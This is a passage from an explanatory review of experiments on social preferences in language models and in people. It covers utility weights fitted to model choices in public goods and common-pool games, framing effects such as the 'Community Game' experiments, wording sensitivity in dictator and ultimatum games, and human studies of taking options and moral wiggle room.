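Here m, q and e are the weights on money, on the payoff gap and on the environment, and their absolute values add up to 1. A negative q means the player likes a large gap. The share a runs from 0, for a player who values only their own money, to 1, for a player who values only the partner's. Without the environment term, the formula is equivalent to Fehr and Schmidt's, with guilt equal to a + q/m and envy equal to q/m − a. A player with a = 0.5 and q = 0 has a guilt of 0.5 and an envy of −0.5, so they value a partner's dollar as much as their own even when the partner is ahead.

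Suppose contributing a token in a one-round public goods game costs the player a net 0.30, gives the partner 0.80 and doesn't affect the environment. The player cares only about money, with weight a on the partner's payoff and 1 − a on their own. At a = 0.5, each token contributed is worth 0.5 × 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.25 to the player, so they should contribute all 10. At a = 0.05, it is worth 0.05 × 0.80 − 0.95 × 0.30 = −0.245, so they should contribute nothing. Contributing becomes worthwhile above a ≈ 0.27.

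Real choices are less tidy, and a low contribution doesn't have to mean a low a. Suppose the game has several rounds and the partner copies the player's last contribution. A selfish player who plans ahead will contribute, because giving up 0.30 now brings in 0.80 in the next round. A selfish player who looks only at the current round won't. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate the preference together with several features of decision-making. These include how heavily a player discounts later rounds, how often they consider only the current one (w), how strongly they tend to repeat their last choice, and how much noise there is in their choices. They also allow for lapses, in which the player picks one of the 11 possible numbers at random:

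probability of a choice = (1 − lapse rate) × [(1 − w) × p(planning ahead) + w × p(current round only)] + lapse rate / 11

The two p terms come from the same kind of formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, with a temperature that sets the amount of noise. If the player with a = 0.5 in the one-round example has a temperature of 0.05 and no lapses, they contribute all 10 tokens only about 40 percent of the time and 8.5 tokens on average. An analyst who ignored this noise might mistake the lower contributions for a weaker preference.

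To separate these explanations, Abels and colleagues varied the partners, returns and number of rounds across 500 scenarios per dilemma. They ran 100 of the scenarios ten times and the rest once, for a total of 1,400 plays of each dilemma for every model and persona. They acknowledge that different combinations of preferences and decision-making can still fit the same choices.

### Equal weight in one task and almost none in the other

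Without a persona, all three models gave about equal weight to their own money and the recipient's in the instruments, so a was about 0.5, but a was close to 0 in every dilemma. The weight on the environment was also high in the instruments and lower in the dilemmas, while the weight on the payoff gap was close to 0 in both.

Different weights can lead to the same choices, so Abels and colleagues also checked behaviour. They used the weights from the instruments to predict what each model would do in the final round of each dilemma. A final round has no future to plan for, so a short planning horizon can't explain a wrong prediction. In all nine combinations of model and dilemma, the model earned more for itself than predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they did well and left their partners with little. Gemma showed a weaker version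 of the same pattern.

Partners did better in the other two dilemmas, but this is little evidence of kindness. A player who contributes enough to prevent a collective loss protects both players' money, and one who holds back from a crowded resource raises both players' returns.

### What carries over between the dilemmas

Abels and colleagues also gave each model 24 persona prompts. One describes indifference to everything, and the other 23 each prescribe a set of weights in ordinary language. The table compares some of the prescribed weights with the average weights that the models' choices implied.

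| Weight | Prescribed | Dilemmas | Instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's share of the weight on money (a) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Partner's share of the weight on money (a) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Payoff gap (q) | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Payoff gap (q) | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Money (m) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Environment (e) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

When the models were told, through a persona, to care about the partner, the estimates of a from the dilemmas were high. These results rule out the possibility that the split arises because the dilemmas or the fitting method always push a towards 0. The models can act on concern for a partner in a dilemma, but they don't do so by default.

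The weights inferred from one dilemma correlated with those from another about as strongly as with the prescribed weights, and in some cases more strongly. Most of this agreement comes from the shared instruction, but some departures from the instructions also seem to recur from game to game, most clearly for the payoff gap. A prescribed weight of −0.5 became −0.27 on average. This could reflect a bias in the models against increasing inequality, but the wording of the instructions could also be responsible. One persona with this weight accepts "a somewhat smaller benefit for others" in return for "sufficiently greater inequality", which sounds like only a mild taste for inequality. Each persona had only one wording, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

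The strictest test used everything fitted in one dilemma, both preferences and decision-making, to predict the choices of the same model with the same persona in another dilemma. Abels and colleagues compared these predictions with those of an ideal player who has exactly the prescribed weights, plans perfectly and almost never errs. In most comparisons, the transferred fit predicted the actual choice at least as often as the ideal player did. The exceptions were predictions for Qwen in the common-pool dilemma and predictions for Muse in the public goods game based on its common-pool fit. Fits from the collective-risk dilemma best predicted choices in the other two games, perhaps because it has something in common with each.

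The transferred fit also gave the actual choices a higher probability than the ideal player did in every comparison, but this was easy to achieve. The ideal player assigns almost no probability to any choice but its top one, so it scores very poorly whenever the language model chooses something else.

Watching a model in one dilemma is therefore about as useful for predicting its choices in another as knowing its instructions. This is evidence of consistency, but it comes from models with personas, while the split between instruments and dilemmas comes from models without them. For models without personas, the main evidence of carry-over is that a was close to 0 in all three dilemmas, which indicates a consistent lack of concern for the partner.

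### Possible explanations of the split

All three models moved in the same direction in all three dilemmas. This counts against the simplest explanation, that the models have no stable preferences and each format produces its own numbers. Arbitrary numbers would probably have scattered. Zhang and colleagues also found evidence against this explanation in a different model, where an internal change derived from the dictator game shifted choices in other games.

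The models may instead have a preference that depends on the situation. The recipient in the instruments is passive, while the partner in a dilemma follows a rule stated in the prompt, which may suggest that the partner is a program. Some of these partners also never contribute, and the formula has no term for reciprocity. A model that is generous only to generous partners would therefore look less altruistic than it is towards them. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because a mixture of generous and ungenerous choices should give an intermediate value of *a*, not one close to 0. Fitting the formula separately to choices made with cooperative and uncooperative partners would help settle the question.

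The models may also be giving textbook answers. Many papers cover tests like the SVO Slider Measure, and most human evaluators would approve of equal concern for both sides. In the public goods game, the textbook answer is to contribute nothing. A model that gave the familiar answer to each task could produce much the same split. Abels and colleagues designed five of the 15 instruments, and one of these divides money between the model and a recipient. If the model's weights in that instrument differed from its weights in the published ones, familiarity would be a likely cause. This would be only a partial test, because the new instrument closely resembles older ones. The pooled estimates don't show whether the weights differ.

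The two tasks may also have differed in reasoning effort. Abels and colleagues set the models to low reasoning effort for the instruments and report no such setting for the dilemmas. More reasoning in the dilemmas could by itself have led the models to put more weight on their own payoffs.

The situation and the textbook remain the two serious explanations. If either is right, a model's answers to the instruments are poor predictors of how it will treat a partner.

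### Twenty-five models in 38 games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation across providers and generations* (Affonso, 2026) reports a much broader experiment, which tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games and looked for stable profiles without fitting a utility function. The strongest models tested were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

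Across ten cooperation games, including four prisoner's dilemmas and three public goods games, the average rate of cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5 Nano also had the lowest score in the trust games, and Anthropic's models scored high on both cooperation and trust. But models that cooperated more did not demand less when they bargained over a sum. The models' shares of the sum ranged from 32 to 51 percent.

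Affonso calls these profiles "strategic personalities" but reports no correlations between games. A rough calculation from the seven developers' averages gives a correlation between cooperation and trust of only about 0.09, which rises to about 0.79 without Meta. Meta's only model in the sample, Llama 3.3 70B, cooperates 19.9 percent of the time, yet its trust score is higher than any other developer's average. With so few data points, including or excluding this one model changes whether cooperation and trust appear to be one trait or two.

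A statistical search for common patterns across all the games points to some structure. The strongest pattern accounts for 24.8 percent of the differences between models and the next for 10.1 percent, compared with about 4 percent for the average pattern among 25 models. But Affonso describes the strongest pattern as the overall intensity of behaviour, so it isn't clearly a social preference.

The final round of a ten-round game is more informative about motives, because cooperation can no longer earn anything in return.

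| Model | Average cooperation | Cooperation in round 10 | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 1.5% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 cooperate more than half the time on average but almost never in the last round, as a selfish player who plans ahead would. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperates in most final rounds. Affonso suggests that Opus treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but concedes that it may simply be failing to work out its best strategy. That is possible, but it takes only one step of reasoning to see that defecting earns more in round 10, and the prompt gives both the round number and the total number of rounds. Opus also responds so strongly to its partner's last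 move that no fixed weight on the partner's payoff could describe its behaviour well. If it has a social preference, much of it is about returning favours.

Part of the ranking reflects who the models played. The nine larger models, including Opus, met only scripted opponents, while the other 16 also played one another. Opus's partners had cooperated before 72 percent of its choices, and those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 before only 50 percent. If Haiku had met cooperation as often as Opus did, its own cooperation after the first round would have been about 51 percent and not 37, and the gap between the two models would have shrunk from about 32 points to 17. (This overcorrects to some extent, because several of the scripts copy the model, and so Opus partly earned its cooperative partners.)

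Profiles also change from one version to the next. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. GPT-5 Nano is a different subject from GPT-4o Mini, even though the same company made both, so a change like this isn't inconsistency in the sense that matters for people.

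### How far the human results are comparable

People partly show the split that Abels and colleagues found in language models. In Blanco and colleagues' experiment, nearly twice as many people defected on a cooperator as the list of dictator choices implied, so people were less generous to an active partner than their choices with a passive recipient suggested. This did not happen in the public goods game, whereas the three models were less generous than predicted in every dilemma.

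The sizes of the two gaps aren't comparable. Blanco and colleagues counted people who made a particular choice, while Abels and colleagues used different games with scripted partners, estimated weights, and compared payoffs. A fair comparison would have people complete the same instruments and dilemmas as the models, with the same disclosed scripts, and fit the same formula to their choices.

The human correlation of about 0.21 between single decisions also doesn't show whether people as a group become more or less generous between games. If everyone became less generous by the same amount from one game to the next, the correlation between the games would stay the same. The low human correlation is therefore not a reason to excuse a general shift in a model's behaviour. Even a high correlation would not have ruled out such a shift in people.

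The persona results also do not show that models are more consistent than people. The weights that Abels and colleagues inferred correlate with the prescribed ones at 0.83 in the instruments and at 0.87 to 0.92 in the dilemmas. These correlations measure how closely the estimates match the instructions, not how closely behavior in one game matches behavior in another. They also come from personas at the extremes and, in the dilemmas, from 1,400 plays each. Blanco and colleagues' players, by contrast, made each decision once, and nobody told them what to value.

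It is hard to predict what stronger models would do in the same tests. In Kumar and colleagues' games, a model ten times larger tended to play closer to the best outcome for the group, but only by about 6 percent of the distance between the selfish outcome and that one. In Affonso's study, Anthropic's larger models cooperated far more than its small ones, though partly because of the partners they met. But GPT-5.3 cooperated less than half as often as the older GPT-4.1.

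## The same game under another description

A framing effect is a change in people's choices when a game's wording changes but its payoffs and rules don't. It looks more damaging to the idea of a stable preference than a mismatch between two different games, because someone who cooperates when the game has one name and defects when it has another faced the same payoffs both times. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2020) point out in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game* that most theories of social preferences, including Fehr and Schmidt's, predict no difference between two descriptions of the same decision.

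### A prisoner's dilemma with two names

In 2004 the psychologists Liberman, Samuels and Ross had American college students play a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. About two thirds of the students told it was the "Community Game" cooperated at the start, compared with about one third of those told it was the "Wall Street Game". The researchers ran a similar experiment with Israeli pilots and their instructors. People asked to predict the players' choices from their reputations failed to tell the cooperators from the defectors and greatly underestimated the effect of the name.

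One reading is that the players had no stable preference and the name supplied one. But a name can also change what a player expects from the other player. Take the invented player from Blanco and colleagues' four games, with an envy of 0.27 and a guilt of 0.525, and have her play their prisoner's dilemma with both players moving at once. Against a cooperator, cooperating is still worth 14 to her and defecting 11.75. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 7 − 10 × 0.27 = 4.3 and defecting 10. When she thinks the other player will cooperate with probability p, her two options are worth:

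cooperate: 14p + 4.3(1 − p) = 4.3 + 9.7p

defect: 11.75p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 1.75p

She does better by cooperating if p is above about 0.72. Suppose the word "community" leads her to expect cooperation from 80 percent of players, and "Wall Street" from 60 percent. She then cooperates when the game is named "community" and defects when it is named "Wall Street", with the same α and β in both cases.

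A player who cares only about her own money has no such threshold. In a single round, defecting earns her £3 more whatever the other player does, so she defects no matter what the game is called. If the name changes players' choices by changing what they expect others to do, the people who respond to it must already care somewhat about what the other player gets, and the framing effect is evidence for a social preference.

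### Preferences or expectations

Ellingsen and colleagues tested this explanation in 2012, using the names "Community Game" and "Stock Market Game". When both players moved at once, they cooperated more under the first name. The difference disappeared when one player moved first and the other could see the move, and also when only one of the two players controlled her own move. In *Social framing and cooperation*, Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2014) explain that a change in preferences should show up whether the players move at once or in turn, while a change in expectations should matter only when they move at once. The sequential version doesn't remove expectations completely, though, because the first mover still has to guess whether the second will cooperate in return.

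The dictator game allows a simpler test because the dictator doesn't have to predict a partner's move. In three large experiments published in 2013, Dreber and colleagues gave dictator games different names and found no significant effect on giving.

Goerg and colleagues included both kinds of game in one experiment with 298 people in Cologne. Each player in their prisoner's dilemma started with 100 Talers, the experiment's currency. In the first version, players could transfer Talers to the other player, and the experimenters doubled whatever they sent. In the second, players could transfer Talers from the other player's account to their own, and the experimenters doubled whatever they left behind. Sending 30 in the first version and taking 70 in the second both leave the player with 70 from her own decision and the other player with 60. The instructions did not use the words "give" and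 "take".

People cooperated more than twice as much in the first version, and they also expected more cooperation from the other player. In a dictator game with the same two descriptions, neither the transfers nor the expectations differed significantly. Only 48 dictators played each version, though, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

Bernold and colleagues measured preferences and expectations separately. Each of their 188 participants in Zurich attended a session titled "Community Game", "Wall Street Game", "Environment Game" or just "Game", and had to type that title into the computer before starting. They then completed a 15-question version of the SVO Slider Measure. Scores were nearly the same under all four titles. The only statistically significant difference, between "Environment Game" and "Game", was small, and a single result of that size among several comparisons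 could easily be due to chance.

The participants then played a public goods game and said how much they expected others to contribute. They expected an average of 11.67 points out of 20 under "Wall Street Game" and 10.56 under "Community Game", so the names had the opposite effect to the one in the 2004 experiment. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) also found higher contributions under "Wall Street", in a repeated game where some players moved before others, but the difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for players' expectations. *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play* (2010) also found that the wording changed both expectations and contributions. Bernold and colleagues report that contributions in that experiment were lower under a "community" label than under a neutral one, possibly because the German participants disliked the word.

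These reversals are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use names to promote cooperation than for the idea of stable preferences, because the same word can suggest different kinds of partners to different groups. A researcher who predicts that "community" will increase cooperation in a group is assuming something about what its members associate with the word, as well as about what they value.

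### Wording that changes giving in dictator games

Expectations about a partner's move can't explain every effect of wording, because some wordings affect dictators. *Mine, Ours or Yours?* compared three sets of instructions commonly used for the dictator game. Some made students see the task as dividing money, and others as being generous with their own money. The average transfer was 52 percent under the first kind and 35 percent under the second.

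Goerg and colleagues also describe an experiment by Capraro and Vanzo in which the dictator decides which of the two players gets 50 cents and which gets nothing. People were more generous when the instructions described the choice in terms of stealing or taking rather than giving or donating.

A preference for money amounts alone can't produce either result. A preference that also covers ownership can produce the first, since someone may feel free to keep her own money and obliged to share money that belongs to both. To produce the second, the player would also have to care about not being a thief, and to judge whether she is one by the experimenter's wording. Researchers can defend a preference too easily this way if they can add a new concern for every wording that changes people's choices. The explanation is much stronger when they measure the belief separately, as Goerg and colleagues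 did with expected transfers, and find that it changes with the choices.

So some framing effects are compatible with a stable preference, but only if the wording gives the player information about something the preference depends on. Language models should get the same allowance.

### A business meeting and a conversation between friends

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, reanalysed an earlier experiment by Lorè and Heydari that comes close to the human one. Three models played a prisoner's dilemma 300 times as a meeting between chief executives and 300 times as a conversation between friends who want to compromise. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read the results off published charts, so the figures are approximate:

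| Model | Cooperation in the business meeting | Cooperation between friends |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99% |
| Llama 2 | 3% | 91% |

These models are several generations old, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the comparison with people is still instructive. GPT-4 could swing by 99 points, against 33 or so in the "Wall Street" experiment, without being more suggestible than people are. Suppose a new name raises everyone's expectation of cooperation from 60 to 80 percent. Only people whose threshold for cooperating lies between those two figures will switch, and if a third of them do, cooperation rises by 33 points. A single player with a threshold of 72 percent switches every time, so in 300 runs of one model the same change in expectations could produce a swing of nearly 100 points. A fair comparison would have each person play under both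 names and count how many switch.

GPT-3.5's choices changed least, but this isn't evidence of firmer values, because a model can also look stable when its choices depend little on the game. In another of the games, where cooperating earns more whatever the other player does, GPT-3.5 cooperated only 19 percent of the time in the business version and 43 percent in the friendly one. GPT-4 cooperated every time in both versions of that game.

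The rates don't show why GPT-4 switched. It may have expected a friend to cooperate, given more weight to a friend's payoff than to a rival executive's, or continued the story the way such stories usually go. Ellingsen and colleagues' design would help separate these explanations. If the model moves second and the prompt states that the other player has already cooperated, its expectations about that move are fixed. If the story still affects its choice, expectations can't be the reason. Changing only the name of the game, without mentioning a friend or an executive, would also remove the second explanation.

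### Forty descriptions of each game

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) ran a much larger test in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*. They divide a prompt into two parts. The payoff-relevant part, x, includes the stakes, the available choices and the consequences of each. The payoff-irrelevant part, z, is everything else in the prompt's description of the problem. A model's behaviour is portable if it depends only on x, so that a rule learned from some descriptions also works for another.

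They used seven decision problems. Four are the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, in which the model plays the dictator, proposer, sender or contributor. The others are a choice between two lotteries, a two-by-two game with a random payoff table, and a "beauty contest", in which the player who names the number closest to some multiple of the group's average wins. ChatGPT helped them write 40 descriptions of each problem. In one dictator game the money is a surprise bonus at work, and in another it is left over from a research project. The recipient is always an anonymous "Recipient #27".

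The models were GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma 3 12B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all small or old by current standards. They answered either straight away or after writing out their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, did three of the problems.

For each game and model, the test has four steps:

1. Draw many values of x, such as dictator endowments between $250 and $2,000, and record the model's choices under every description.
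2. Pool the choices from several "source" descriptions and fit a straight-line formula that predicts the choice from x.
3. Fit the same kind of formula to choices from one "target" description that was not among the sources.
4. Use both formulas to predict further choices under the target description, and measure how much the results differ.

For the last step, Dong and colleagues pair each prediction with the amount the model actually chose. They sort the predictions into 20 bins and compare how often each combination of bin and actual choice occurs under the two formulas:

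total variation = ½ × sum of |share under the source formula − share under the target formula|

The total variation is 0 if the two formulas produce the same combinations equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same combination. However someone grades the combinations from 0 to 1, the average grades under the two formulas can't differ by more than the total variation.

### Large scores from small differences

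The four main models had an average total variation of 0.349 over the seven problems. The table shows the averages by problem, along with the effect of written reasoning and the number of choices available to the model.

| Problem | Total variation | Change with written reasoning | Available choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0.052 | −0.048 | 2 |
| Two-by-two game | about 0.20 | −0.265 | 2 |
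| Beauty contest | about 0.20 | −0.010 | 11 to 51 |
| Public goods game | 0.464 | −0.067 | 301 to 2,001 |
| Ultimatum game | 0.480 | +0.093 | 50,001 to 200,001 |
| Dictator game | 0.525 | +0.012 | 251 to 2,001 |
| Trust game | 0.525 | −0.044 | 1,001 to 10,001 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that problems which invite thoughts of fairness and cooperation depend most on the wording. But the four social games are also the four with hundreds or thousands of possible answers, which affects the measure. If nearly every amount in the data occurs only once, the total variation is the share of cases in which the two predictions fall into different bins, which can happen even when they differ only slightly.

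Suppose a model gives 30 percent of its endowment under the source descriptions and 31 percent under the target description. The two predictions never differ by more than $20, but about 40 percent of them land in different bins, even though the bins are about $27 wide. This gives a total variation of about 0.40 if every amount is unique. If the data recorded only that the model gave something, the total variation for the same two formulas would be about 0.04. The number of choices could therefore account for much of the gap between the lottery and the dictator game.

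Random error also raises the score. A model whose choices did not depend on the wording would still score above zero, because both formulas are estimated from a limited number of noisy choices. More flexible formulas, which pick up more of this noise, gave higher scores, up to 0.611. Dong and colleagues interpret the increase as evidence that flexible formulas detect more dependence on wording, but overfitting would also raise the scores.

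Their other measures suggest that the models' choices depend much less on the description. The typical prediction error was about 3 percent larger with the source formula than with the target formula when the models answered straight away, and about 1 percent larger when they reasoned in writing first. Knowing which description a model had read explained an additional 7.6 percent of the variation in its choices without reasoning, and 3.4 percent with it. By prediction error, the ultimatum game (0.035 on a logarithmic scale) and the trust game (0.029) are still among the worst, but the two-by-two game (0.026), which doesn't involve dividing money, is close behind.

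The wording clearly affected these models, but it is harder to say how much it affected their generosity. The simplest measure would be the average share they gave under each of the 40 descriptions.

### What written reasoning changes

Written reasoning lowered the average total variation from 0.373 to 0.326. Most of the improvement came from the two-by-two game, where the payoff table is visible and the reasoning is mostly about strategy. In the ultimatum game, reasoning increased total variation. The number of available choices can't explain the increase, since it was the same with and without reasoning.

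Dong and colleagues suggest that a model can also elaborate on the story when it reasons. In the ultimatum game, 89 percent of the written answers mentioned fairness, and a model that reasons about what is fair between two co-authors may well make a different offer from one that reasons about a shared grant. The written answers covered only 78 percent of the payoff-relevant numbers in that game, compared with all of them in the lottery.

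DeepSeek-R1 was close to the best of the other models on the lottery, the beauty contest and the two-by-two game. It didn't play any of the four games about sharing money, so its results don't show whether stronger reasoning makes a model's generosity depend less on wording.

### Must an aligned model ignore the wording?

Dong and colleagues also argue that sensitivity to payoff-irrelevant wording is a failure of alignment. They assume that the satisfaction of the evaluator, the person on whose behalf the model decides, depends only on the model's choice and on x. They also assume that for every x, exactly one way of choosing is best for the evaluator. An aligned model, in their argument, always chooses in that way, so it must behave identically in any two prompts with the same x. If it doesn't, it is making a worse choice than it could in at least one of them.

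The conclusion follows from the premises, and the same reasoning applies to a model's own preferences if the model takes the evaluator's place. However, the premises are less certain than the reasoning.

The second premise rules out ties. A dictator whose guilt is exactly 0.5 has a tie, so she could give nothing from a bonus and half of leftover project funds without acting against her preference. Dong and colleagues accept in an appendix that, without the uniqueness assumption, a model can serve the evaluator perfectly and still choose differently under different wordings. Exact ties are rare, but near-ties are common, and with a near-tie a change of wording may greatly change the choice with almost no loss to anyone.

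The first premise is a bigger problem. It requires x to contain everything that matters, but in most of these games the best choice also depends on what another player will do. In one version of the ultimatum game, the players divide the advance for a co-authored book, and the responder is "a collaborator who was also involved in the work". Suppose a purely selfish proposer has $100,000 to divide. If a stranger would accept $30,000 with a probability of 0.9, that offer earns the proposer $63,000 on average, which is better than the $50,000 from a safe even split. If a co-author would accept it with a probability of only 0.6, the offer earns $42,000 on average, and the even split is better. So even a purely selfish proposer should choose differently under the two descriptions, although the amounts and rules are identical.

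Dong and colleagues could count such facts as part of x in their own framework. They keep the other player's role fixed in several games, and all of the ultimatum rewrites use the same collaborator. But the source of the money still varies, and so does the other player's apparent claim to that money. In one trust game, the money is in the business account of a company that the sender co-owns with the recipient. Dong and colleagues treat all of this as z, but someone who thinks that partners have a claim on joint funds would count it as part of x.

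The argument is strongest for wording that a player has no reason to care about. It is also stronger for a model acting for someone else than for one whose own preferences are in question, because a user may want a decision based only on the amounts and can say so in advance.

### The missing human players

No people played Dong and colleagues' 40 versions, so their results can't show whether the models depend on wording more than people do. The dictator instructions in *Mine, Ours or Yours?* give some idea of what a human score might be. If people gave 35 percent of any endowment under one description and 52 percent under another, their total variation would be close to 1 for endowments like those in Dong and colleagues' study, far above the models' dictator average of 0.525. This comparison unfairly favours the models, because it sets a large difference between two kinds of instructions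 against an average over many rewrites. But it shows that a score of 0.5 isn't evidence of inhuman inconsistency.

For a proper benchmark, researchers would have to give the same descriptions to a large group of people and analyse their choices in the same way. They would also need each person to play several versions, because individual switches in opposite directions can cancel out in a group's average.

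### Wording that carries no information

A fairer test of stability would use changes that give the player no relevant information, such as reversing the order of "keep" and "share", swapping the labels A and B, or changing Recipient #27 to Recipient #31. None of these is a reason to expect a different kind of partner, a different norm or a different owner of the money. If such a change systematically alters how much a player gives, the difference can't be explained as a response to new information, as it could in the "Community Game".

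It isn't always obvious whether a new description changes only the wording. Dong and colleagues list "Participant 365", "Employee 47" and "Player A" as labels that leave the payoff problem unchanged, but "employee" suggests a workplace, with its own customs about sharing. Researchers can check by showing each version to a separate group of people and asking what they would expect the other player to do, who they think the money belongs to, and what most people would consider appropriate. If the answers don't differ between versions, people don't treat the wording as informative.

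A model needs the same check, because words that mean little to a person may give it information. Dong and colleagues' basic ultimatum prompt begins with "Standard ultimatum experiment", while a rewrite begins with a scenario about a research grant. The first phrase adds almost nothing for a student in a laboratory, but a model trained on many papers about the ultimatum game may infer from it what kind of answer usually follows.

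Buchanan and Foster found that list position affected models' investment choices, which is some evidence that models fail this stricter test. We also need to know how much the same change affects people's choices in a game about sharing. The naming experiments don't show this, because "community", "Wall Street" and "stealing" all mean something to the players.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose individual gifts in a dictator game have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With 48 dictators per version, as in Goerg and colleagues' experiment, researchers have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 14 points. To detect a 3-point difference equally reliably, they need about 1,100 dictators per version. Researchers can easily run a model thousands of times, so they will find small effects of option order in models that they would miss in people. Unless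 the human experiment is large enough to detect effects of the same size, a significant result for the model and a null result for people may reflect only the difference in sample size.

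## Giving when the options, the stakes or the recipient change

When an experimenter changes a game's options, the money at stake or the other player, rather than just the wording, someone with stable social preferences should change some choices and not others, and we can usually work out which. In three well-known experiments, people didn't follow these predictions very closely. Some stopped giving when they should have continued, and others kept contributing when nobody else could benefit.

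### A dictator who can also take

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, gave every student $5 and each dictator another $5. In the baseline, the dictator could pass any part of the extra $5 to an anonymous student in another room, in steps of 50 cents. A second version also let the dictator take $1 from the other student. A third let the dictator take up to $5. The fourth had the same options as the third, but both students first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

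| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer | Median transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 | $1.00 |
| Can take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 | $0 |
| Can take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 | −$4.50 |
| Can take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 | $0 |

Some of this is unsurprising, because a dictator who gives nothing in the baseline may have wanted to take money all along. But a dictator who gives $1 has chosen not to keep that dollar. If she likes a division less the further it is from her favourite one, she has no reason to switch to taking, or to giving nothing, just because taking is now possible. The share of givers should therefore have stayed near 71 percent when the money was again a gift. Each student played only one version, and with 24 dictators the true baseline share could be anywhere from about 50 to 85 percent. Even so, the drop is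 too large to be chance.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula also fits the last row poorly. It predicts that a dictator whose guilt is above 0.5 will give $2.50, which makes the two players equal, and that one whose guilt is below 0.5 will take the full $5. Only a dictator whose guilt is exactly 0.5 might stay at zero, yet 66 percent of the dictators who had earned their money neither gave nor took.

List argues that people infer from the options which social norm applies. In the baseline, giving nothing is the most selfish choice available, and an experimenter has just handed the dictator some money and asked whether she would like to share it. When she can also take money, giving nothing looks fairly decent. A dictator who cared only about avoiding the most selfish option would give 50 cents in the baseline, give nothing when she can take $1, and take $4.50 when she can take $5. The median dictator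 in the $5 version did take $4.50. However, the people who gave in the baseline gave $1.88 on average, so avoiding the most selfish option can't have been their only motive.

Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, had already found that a taking option could reverse people's generosity. In the treatment closest to List's, dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. Bardsley considers whether people value an option differently depending on the alternatives, or whether their giving is an artefact of the experiment, with participants doing what seems expected of them. He thinks his data favour the second explanation.

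The artefact explanation fits the disappearance of giving better than it fits what people did when they could take money. Fewer than half the dictators in the third version took the whole $5. When the money was earned, only 13 of 47 took anything. Leaving $5 with a stranger costs a dictator as much as giving away $5, so many of these students gave up money for someone else's benefit. List concludes that social preferences matter in this game, but not in the form the usual models give them.

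The experiment does rule out treating the average gift as a measure of how much people value a stranger's dollar, because the familiar figure of about 20 percent depends on which options the experimenter offers. A language model that also gives 20 percent has matched people under one list of options. Under another list that allows taking money, the model might take it or refuse to.

### Choosing not to know

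In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), the dictator chooses between option A, which pays her $6, and option B, which pays her $5. What the other player gets depends on which of two games they are in:

| Dictator's choice | Conflicting interests | Shared interests |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 for the dictator, $1 for the other | $6 for the dictator, $5 for the other |
| B | $5 for the dictator, $5 for the other | $5 for the dictator, $1 for the other |

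When dictators knew that their interests conflicted with the other player's, 74 percent chose B, giving up a dollar so that the other player would get four more. In the hidden version, a coin flip had decided whether their interests conflicted, and dictators could click a button to find out. About half didn't click. Among all the dictators whose interests did conflict, only 37 percent chose B.

A preference about outcomes can't explain this. Suppose a dictator values a dollar for the other player w times as much as a dollar for herself. When she knows their interests conflict, she chooses B if 4w is more than 1, or w is above 0.25. If she doesn't click, the other player gets $3 on average whichever option she chooses, so she may as well take A. If she clicks, she can choose B when their interests conflict and A when they don't. This lowers her own average payoff from $6 to $5.50 and raises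 the other player's from $3 to $5. She therefore gains from clicking if 2w is more than 0.5, so again w must be above 0.25. Everyone who would choose B when informed should therefore want the information.

The percentages also give a rough idea of who avoided learning the payoffs. Of 100 dictators in the conflicting game, about 50 don't click, 37 click and choose B, and 13 click and choose A. If this group is like the first one, 26 of the 100 would choose A when fully informed. Thirteen of those clicked, so the other 13 are among the 50 who didn't. The remaining 37 who didn't click would have shared if the experimenter had told them the payoffs.

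A click takes a little effort, and people may also feel less responsible for failing to do something than for doing it. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) removed both differences by having dictators open one of two folders, one that showed the other player's payoffs and one that hid them. Not even the experimenters could tell who had chosen what. The share of generous choices fell from 78 to 22 percent. However, the groups were tiny. The percentages and the reported significance level match what 7 of 9 and 2 of 9 would produce, so the study is much stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

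Dana and colleagues think that many people feel compelled to give without "really valuing the corresponding outcome". That describes the 37 in 100 who would share if told but prefer not to know, not the 37 who clicked, found out that a generous choice would cost them a dollar, and made it anyway. The average can therefore fall by half even though some people's behaviour hasn't changed.

### Contributing when nobody else benefits

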